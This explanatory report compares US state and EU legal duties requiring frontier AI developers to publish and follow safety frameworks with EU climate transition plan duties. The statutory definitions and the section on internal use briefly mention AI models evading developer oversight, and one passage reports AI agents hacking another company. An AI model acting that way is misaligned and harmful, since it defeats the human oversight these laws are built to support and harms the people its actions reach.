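# Legal duties to publish and follow frontier AI safety frameworks, compared with climate transition plan duties

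## What is a duty to have a risk plan, and how do climate law and AI law use it?

A plan duty legally requires a company to write its own plan for managing a stated risk, and usually to publish that plan, follow it and keep it current. The legislature names the risk and lists the topics the plan must cover, and the company decides what to put under each. Food processors and chemical plants have had duties like this since the 1990s. Since 2025, laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have imposed similar duties on the largest developers of artificial intelligence, which must keep a *framework* of written protocols for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models.

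Climate law offers a recent, discouraging precedent. In 2024 the EU adopted a law requiring large companies to have and carry out a *transition plan*, a plan for bringing the business into line with climate targets. The EU repealed that requirement in 2026, before it applied to any company.

A complete plan duty has six steps. The company writes the plan, publishes it, follows it and updates it; a public authority supervises the company; and the company pays a penalty if it fails at any of this. Legislatures often leave steps out, so two laws that both require a plan can have little else in common. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a Massachusetts law under which firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse how they use them, write a plan for using less, get a state-authorised planner to certify it and send planning reports to state agencies.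 The firms do not have to carry the plan out, and the public never sees it, because the state treats it as proprietary. Under the federal rule on accidental chemical releases, by contrast, inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency may arrive unannounced and check both that a plant's plan meets the rule and that the plant has followed it.

### Why a legislature lets the company write the plan

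Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage at which government intervenes in a firm's work. A technology-based rule governs how the firm acts, for instance by requiring a particular filter. A performance-based rule governs the results, for instance by capping a pollutant. A third type, which they call *management-based regulation*, governs the planning stage. The firm must identify its hazards, choose its own controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong.

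Their clearest example is meat safety. US Department of Agriculture inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the department began to require each meat and poultry plant to map its process from the point where food enters, identify the "critical control points" where it could remove or reduce a hazard, and set a limit for each one. The plant must also write down how often it will check each limit and what it will do after a breach. It chooses the limits itself and can start without approval. The department can still read the plan and the records, take its own samples, and find a violation if the plan falls short or the plant ships contaminated food.

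Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether to make firms write their own plans depends on two costs. The first is the cost to government of measuring the harm a firm produces. If that cost is low, a performance standard will usually work and leave the firm free to find the cheapest way of meeting it. The second is the cost of working out what firms ought to do, which depends on how alike they are and how stable their technology is. If firms are similar and change slowly, government can prescribe a method. The theoretical argument for making firms write the plan is strong when government cannot readily measure the harm and practice in the sector varies or keeps changing, because each firm then knows far more than the regulator about how its operations cause harm.

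Even with this knowledge, the firm lacks a motive to use it for the public. It may not look for hazards when the search costs more than it expects to gain. A planning mandate forces it to look. The firm will gladly adopt the fixes that pay for themselves, but others will benefit the public at the firm's expense. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the regulator may have to require firms to implement those fixes as well as plan them, which is why the third step, following the plan, matters so much later. They call the benefits of this approach "just potential" because firms will probably not carry out the costly parts unless the rule makes them take the public goal seriously. Coglianese and Nash are more skeptical in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They think such strategies can yield positive results, but doubt that the results are large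 or reliable enough for environmental protection to rest mainly on them.

Severe AI risk fits the measurement condition well. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, targets *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A regulator can't set a performance standard by counting such events,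 because a single one is already a disaster and several years without one are weak evidence about the next model.

The second condition holds in part. AI changes so fast that a prescribed method could be obsolete within a year or two, and the legislature noted the rapid pace of change in its findings. But there are few frontier developers, and they build broadly similar systems in broadly similar ways, unlike the varied businesses in food processing. This leaves more room for common standards than in the theory's hard case.

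Two more recent works apply this reasoning to AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed regulatory barriers are unrealistic for AI and that management-based rules, which they compare to a leash, will work better. They accept that this approach demands human oversight. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that a government that acts before it has enough evidence may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. In their account, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices because the companies hold much of the expertise, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. This is an informed account from people close to the policy. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped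 lead the state working group behind the law and has since joined Anthropic, a developer the law covers.

Carbon dioxide is a much worse fit for a planning duty. Coglianese and Lazer use it as their example of an output that government can estimate from a firm's inputs, without detectors. On their theory, the natural tool is a performance standard or a market in permits, and the EU does run an emissions trading system. A transition plan duty therefore needs a different justification. The best one is probably that companies differ enormously and that the emissions in question, which lie as far off as 2050, cannot be measured yet. Because it has the trading system, the EU can drop its transition plan duty and still regulate carbon. California has no such fallback for catastrophic AI risk. Without the framework duty, SB 53 would mainly require reports on new models and incidents and protect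 whistleblowers.

The purpose of publication is also somewhat ambiguous. Coglianese and Lazer treat information as the goal of a disclosure rule meant to inform the public, but they count a disclosure rule meant to make managers think harder about harm as an elementary form of management-based regulation. SB 53 has both purposes. The legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", and the operative section requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. Readers will therefore judge the law by what the public learns or by what developers do, depending on whether they see it as a transparency law or a safety law.

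### What remains of the climate duty

The strongest climate plan duty was Article 22 of the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), which the EU adopted in 2024. It required member states to make large companies "adopt and put into effect" a transition plan (European Union, 2025, consolidated version). An EU company counted as large if it had more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover. The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", at making the company's business model and strategy compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C and with the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050.

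Article 22 was fairly specific about contents. A plan needed:

- climate targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050, resting on conclusive scientific evidence, with absolute emission cuts where appropriate
- the main actions the company would take to reach them, including changes to its products where appropriate
- an explanation of the investment behind the plan, with figures
- a description of the role of the company's management and supervisory bodies.

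The company had to update the plan every year and describe its progress. If it had already reported a transition plan under the EU's separate reporting rules, it counted as having *adopted* one, but it still had to put the plan into effect. The directive required national authorities to oversee the plan's "adoption and design", but contained no comparable requirement for its execution. An authority could still investigate a suspected breach of any obligation in the directive, but it was evidently not meant to check routinely whether companies carried out their plans.

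The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, deleted Article 22 before any of it was tested. It also removed transition plans from the supervisors' mandate and cancelled the guidance on them that the European Commission was due to issue. The Omnibus took effect on 18 March 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026). The rest of the CSDDD concerns human rights and environmental harm in companies' operations and supply chains. It now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and will not apply until July 2029.

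According to the preamble, the EU dropped the transition plan rules because the paperwork would have been too heavy a burden for companies and their supervisors, and because the rules might have left companies unsure what the law required. While the proposal was pending, a group of legal academics had predicted that weakening Article 22 would instead lead to more litigation, with courts in each member state filling the gap in their own way. Their statement is reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *25 legal academics express concern over Omnibus proposal*. They wanted the Commission to keep the duty and explain it through clear guidance.

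It is too early to know who was right about litigation. On guidance, the academics seem to have the stronger argument. The Commission's guidance on transition plans, which was meant to clarify the duty, was not due until July 2027, and the EU dropped the duty as unclear more than a year before then. Guidance might not have answered the separate complaint about burden.

Two EU climate plan duties survive, and both are in force. One is a disclosure duty under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). A company within the directive's scope must disclose its transition plan or explain why it has none, according to The Chancery Lane Project, a group that drafts climate clauses for contracts. The CSRD does not require the company to have a plan or follow one. The Omnibus kept this duty but reduced the number of companies it covers. A first group of large listed companies already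 has to report. For financial years starting in 2027 or later, the duty will cover companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees. Until then, member states may exempt listed companies that will fall below the new thresholds. The Commission is also simplifying the detailed reporting standards, and Mondaq's *Omnibus I update* (2026) expected the revised version in the last quarter of 2026.

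The other surviving duty applies to banks. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank must have a plan for the financial risks it faces from environmental, social and governance factors. A&L Goodbody's *Prudential transition plans under the Capital Requirements Directive* says that banks needed these plans by 11 January 2026 and that national regulators must assess how robust they are. The European Banking Authority's detailed guidelines, announced in *The EBA publishes its final Guidelines on the management of ESG risks* (2025), have applied since the same day, with up to a year longer for small and simple banks. The Sustainable Finance Lab's *Making prudential transition plans matter* says banks must plan ten years ahead. The plan goes to the supervisor, and the public sees it only if the bank chooses to publish it, according to *EBA's newly released transition plan guidelines*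 (2025), a research note from the French bank Natixis.

The bank plan also has a narrower purpose than its name suggests. A "prudential" plan protects the bank from losses, such as those on loans to companies vulnerable to carbon prices or lawsuits. Under such a plan, a bank can keep financing high emissions if it controls the risk.

EU climate law no longer requires all these steps together. Reporting companies must publish a plan if they have one, and banks must write a plan and show it to a supervisor. Article 22 would have required large companies in general to carry out a climate plan. The AI laws combined the duties to publish a plan and follow it at about the time the EU was separating them in climate law.

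### From company policies to SB 53

AI developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) reports that Anthropic called its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test their models for safety and to establish safety and security protocols. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes the commitments as a public template for the documents that followed.

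When the research organisation METR compared the policies, there were at least twelve, from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, the Korean internet firm Naver and the Emirati group G42. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies have several elements in common. The company names *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. It describes how it will stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and prevent users from misusing dangerous capabilities. It also says when it would halt deployment.

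The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, reviewed five of these frameworks. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) argues that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk, that their mechanisms leave dangerous gaps, and that they communicate in ways that hide the hard problems. MIRI compares the frameworks with risk assessment in mature fields, where the worst case is far milder and the thing being assessed cannot subvert the assessment. A company could reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to meet such a demanding standard. The criticism still matters for a plan duty, because a law that turns a company's framework into an obligation gives legal force to whatever the company wrote, even if it has gaps.

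California's first attempt relied less on the companies. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made the leading developers assess whether their models could kill people on a large scale or disable essential public systems. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news outlet, reports that the bill would also have required annual third-party audits of safety practices and a kill switch. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024.

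People still argue about the veto, more so since OpenAI's agents hacked another company in the summer of 2026. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was then running for Congress, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident, though his claim is hard to test. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who signed the letter, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna would prefer federal regulation. With the veto, California gave up a requirement for outside audits, and it has not replaced that requirement in SB 53.

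After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". It also said that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks and of possible loss of control had grown since its March draft.

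Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener used the report to rewrite SB 53, a narrower bill that until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His announcement of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the amended bill would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report the most critical incidents. It said these requirements would write developers' existing voluntary commitments into law, so that all developers would compete on equal terms. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

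In SB 53, the California Legislature likewise found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The law applies its framework duty to *large frontier developers*, meaning developers of a frontier model that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The duty is modest in one respect, because most of these companies were already producing frameworks. But those policies were voluntary, and a developer could abandon one at the risk of some embarrassment. SB 53 makes having a framework and complying with it a legal obligation for large frontier developers.

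### The four AI regimes

Scholars have compared AI regulation with regulation in many other fields. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws lessons about documentation from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Comparisons with climate policy are more general. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published by Resources, starts from the resemblance between AI policies and policies that protect communities from climate change and the energy transition. *Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers how climate governance spread across sectors and what AI has in common with solar geoengineering. No published work appears to compare the AI framework duties directly with climate transition plan duties, so this report's comparison is based mainly on the legal texts.

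The EU imposes a framework duty differently from California. Its AI Act regulates *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois followed California's model.

| Regime | Main dates | Name of the company's plan |
|---|---|---|
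| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Act adopted in 2024; Code published in July 2025; duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | Safety and Security Framework |
| California, SB 53 | SB 1047 vetoed in September 2024; working group report in June 2025; SB 53 signed on 29 September 2025 and in effect from January 2026 | Frontier AI framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Frontier AI framework |
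| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Adopted after SB 53 and before November 2026 | Frontier AI framework |

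## What must developers publish under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework covering all its frontier models and a transparency report for each new model it releases. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses in-house. New York and Illinois copied this scheme, often word for word, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

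### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a *foundation model* trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operations counted include the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this later work could push a model over the threshold even if the first run stayed below it. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, which may be many months before release.

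The second test is revenue. The $500 million threshold for a "large" frontier developer counts its affiliates' revenue and revenue from any business. A small AI laboratory inside a retail group could therefore count as large, while a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little would not. Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a developer's ability to pay for compliance, but a poor proxy for how dangerous its models are. The California Legislature's findings say it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledge that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the Legislature may then need to pass another law.

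Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must have a framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and tell the state about internal use. The civil penalties for breaking these duties also apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face few legal consequences if they don't comply.

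A fixed computing threshold will become outdated as training methods change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", though it cannot change them itself. It must consider, among other factors, whether people outside the developer can verify that the law covers a given model. At present they may have to guess, because none of the three laws requires developers to publish how much computing power they used to train a model.

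### What a framework must contain

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
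5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how much a model must change before it needs a new transparency report
7. securing unreleased model weights against tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure the company carries out these processes
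10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The list sets no minimum standard for any topic. Suppose one developer sets its biological threshold at a model that can guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that can replace a team of specialists. Both have described their approach to topic 2, though the second may release models without safeguards that the first would require. Topic 5 is even looser. A developer that writes "we use outside evaluators when we judge it useful" has described its approach, and a developer that writes that it uses none probably has too.

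SB 53 somewhat limits the developer's freedom by defining a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document containing no mitigations would arguably not qualify. The developer must also comply with whatever it writes, which gives it a reason to promise little.

The range of risks covered is also narrow. Catastrophic risk excludes harm from information available elsewhere to anyone in much the same form, harm from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A collapse in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion in property damage. A framework can satisfy the law without mentioning discrimination, ordinary consumer fraud or lawful military use of the model by the federal government.

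Article 22 of the CSDDD also left the company to write the plan, but it was more demanding because it fixed the climate goal and the target years. SB 53 defines the catastrophe but lets the developer decide how likely one may be before it must hold a model back. John Bailey defends the general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He thinks lawmakers should begin with required disclosure because AI outpaces detailed rules. This is a good argument for leaving the choice of tests and safeguards to developers, but a weaker one for letting them set the acceptable level of risk, which need not change with each new model.

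### The report for each model

A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report, which every frontier developer owes, contains:

- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
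- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

None of this required information concerns catastrophic risk, so a frontier developer with $450 million in revenue can release a very capable model in California without publishing whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The disclosure about evaluators partly makes up for the looseness of topic 5, because a developer may use no outside evaluators but must disclose this for each model, which lets readers compare it with its competitors.

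The assessments summarised in a transparency report are those the developer carried out "pursuant to" its own framework, so if the framework calls for few assessments, the report will have little to summarise. Under topic 6, the developer also decides how much it can change a model before it must publish a new report.

The paperwork should be light for the leading companies. A developer can put the required information in a larger document, including a *system card* or *model card*, the reports that AI companies already publish with new models. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry practice in these disclosures.

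### Internal use and redactions

Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. The laws require a report only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. They exclude sharing a model mainly for its development or evaluation, and Illinois also excludes sharing for research. A company may use its most capable model in-house for months before releasing it, or may never release it. If such a model evades its developer's control, it could cause harm before the public knows it exists.

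SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models through topics 4 and 10 of the framework and through a separate reporting duty. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of this risk. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can submit the summaries confidentially.

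The word "any" may matter, because the developer must summarise the assessments it has made but the reporting section does not require it to make one each quarter. How often it assesses internal use depends on its framework. The public will not see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. There are good security reasons for this, since a summary might describe weaknesses in a company's controls, but it leaves the public with only the framework's general description for unreleased models.

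In all three states, developers may redact parts of the documents they publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The developer initially decides which redactions are "necessary", and SB 53 does not require it to send the unredacted text to anyone. "Trade secrets" is the ground most open to abuse, since a developer could plausibly claim that its test methods are commercially valuable. Developers must explain their redactions, so readers can at least see where text has been removed. In Illinois, the independent auditors who start work in 2028 will be able to read the unredacted versions.

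### How New York's law differs

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The New York bill was tougher than SB 53. Cooley reports that it required annual independent audits and prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and models derived from them through *distillation*, which trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs.

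Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She wrote in her signing memo that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced almost the whole text with California's, removing the audit, the deployment ban, the cost test and the provision on distilled models. A developer can now distil a powerful model into a smaller one without falling under the law, as long as it doesn't use more than 10^26 operations.

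Some descriptions of New York's law still rely on the old version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a $100 million computing-cost test and a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries for New York. The amended text, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), contains neither. Its thresholds are the same as California's, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

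The new text still differs from California's law in a few ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks "identical", which is true of the topics but not of this wording. New York's attorney general could argue that a vague framework breaks the law even if it touches on all ten topics. The wording still sets no minimum level of safety, because a developer can describe a weak safeguard in detail.

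New York also gives its regulator more control. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months, while California requires only notice. A California developer could therefore choose a long interval and leave the state to argue later that it was unreasonable, although Cooley describes the two states' rules on this as matching. New York also exempts the summaries from its public records law, but the exemption cites section 1421 of the act when the duty is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and someone may eventually test it.

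The office can also write rules. It may consider requiring more reporting or publication, and the act's examples include making developers send it their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported in September that Hochul has said New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably take a new statute, since the rulemaking section covers rules that carry out the existing duties or add disclosures.

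The largest addition is a *disclosure statement*. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has filed one and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the preceding five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The requirement somewhat resembles a licence, but the office does not judge whether the developer or its model is safe.

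The portal for these filings opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The office that runs it is now called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 has no comparable exemption and no express territorial limit.

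### Illinois, and when its duties begin

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) both report that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Law firms describe the Illinois start dates differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says "certain obligations", including the audit, start in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says "many substantive compliance obligations" start then. Clark Hill (2026) lists the framework and the audit as starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists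 the same two in its opening summary, but a later passage puts "beginning January 1, 2028" before a list that also includes transparency reports and incident reports. A developer that relied on that passage could fail to meet those reporting duties for a year.

The statute settles the matter. Its last section, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, makes the act effective on 1 January 2027. Any duty without a date of its own therefore starts on that day. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as enacted, only two duties carry a later date:

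- Section 10(a), on writing, publishing and complying with a framework, begins on 1 January 2028.
- Section 10(d), on the annual independent audit, begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

Transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, the ban on false statements and the whistleblower protections all begin in 2027. The disclosure statement requirement also begins in 2027, as section 18 expressly states.

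In 2027, Illinois requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but does not yet require it to have a framework. The sensible reading is that the framework it must already have for California counts, because the Illinois act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whichever law prompted the company to write them.

Illinois uses California's wording for the ten topics, including "approaches", and has the same redaction rules. It also requires large developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could use software to compare summaries across companies, but a common format doesn't establish that a summary is true. Developers send internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office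 of Homeland Security. As in New York, a developer appears to need the agency's agreement to use a different schedule. Developers must also file a disclosure statement much like New York's, but they must renew it every year.

All three states would let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules, but California and New York would do so only for incident reporting. In Illinois, a developer that meets a qualifying federal standard counts as complying with the whole act, including the framework duty. To qualify, the standard must require independent audits at least as strict as those the state requires.

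### One developer in three states

Harrow, an invented company, has its headquarters in San Francisco and sells access to its models throughout the United States. In August 2026 it begins training its first model above the threshold, expecting to use 3 × 10^26 operations. Harrow and its affiliates had $300 million in revenue in 2025 and will have $620 million in 2026. Harrow plans to release the model in March 2027.

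From August 2026, Harrow is a frontier developer under California law. It must report any critical safety incident, but it has nothing to publish because it has not yet deployed the model. On 1 January 2027 it becomes a large frontier developer, since its revenue in the preceding calendar year exceeded $500 million. None of the laws gives it a grace period for the framework, so it needs to have one ready by New Year's Day. It then owes the following:

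- In California, Harrow must publish a framework on its website that covers the ten topics. In March it must publish a transparency report with the basic facts and the risk summaries. Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use.
- In New York, Harrow must have filed a disclosure statement and must pay its share of the office's costs. It owes the same kinds of document as in California, but the framework must describe "in detail" how Harrow handles each topic, and the office must agree to any change from the three-month schedule.
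- In Illinois, Harrow must file a second disclosure statement and pay a fee. In March it must publish a transparency report with machine-readable summaries, and it must send internal-use summaries to the emergency management agency. The framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on the same day, because the alternative date, 90 days after Harrow first qualified, falls in April 2027.

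Harrow would probably write one framework to New York's wording and use it everywhere. One system card, with machine-readable summaries, could serve as its transparency report in all three states. Illinois's delay makes little difference to the public because Harrow's framework will already be online. The delay mainly affects enforcement, because Illinois cannot penalise Harrow before 2028 for failing to publish a framework.

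If Harrow's revenue dropped to $450 million in 2027, it would stop being a large frontier developer in 2028, even if its next model were far more capable. It could then take down its framework and leave risk assessments out of its transparency reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
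| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Same | Same |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Transparency report | Basic facts from all frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
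| Internal-use summaries | To the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | To the office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on a schedule it agrees to | To the emergency management agency every three months, or on a schedule it agrees to |
| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal compliance | Same | Same |
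| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| University exemption | None | Academic AI research at accredited New York institutions | None |

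## What does EU law require, and how binding is the Code of Practice?

The three US state laws require a framework but let the developer decide most of its contents. In the EU, by contrast, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk but does not mention a framework. The framework requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can choose not to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, and will probably find it harder to prove compliance.

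### The duties in the AI Act

The duties apply to models with systemic risk and fall on the model's *provider*, roughly the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a figure that the European Commission still gave in July 2026. This is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act has no revenue test, so it can cover smaller companies and weaker models.

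The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties. Their statement, which opens *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, cites estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. This worried them, and they wanted the Commission to use the tools it has, such as raising the threshold or giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Their request seems right, because a process designed for a handful of leading companies would be a heavy burden for the rest.

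The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the wording of the four duties. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave)
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
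- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not require the provider to publish anything. Its terms are very general, so the provider has to work out how much mitigation is enough.

Still, a developer that follows a weak framework may satisfy SB 53 but break Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires it to actually mitigate the risk. The Commission would find such a breach harder to prove, because it would have to show what adequate mitigation looked like.

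The Act may be weaker on models that a company uses only internally. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider could therefore argue that the Act does not apply to a model it has only used in-house. The US state laws explicitly cover such models.

### What signing the Code changes

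The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and member states. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk.

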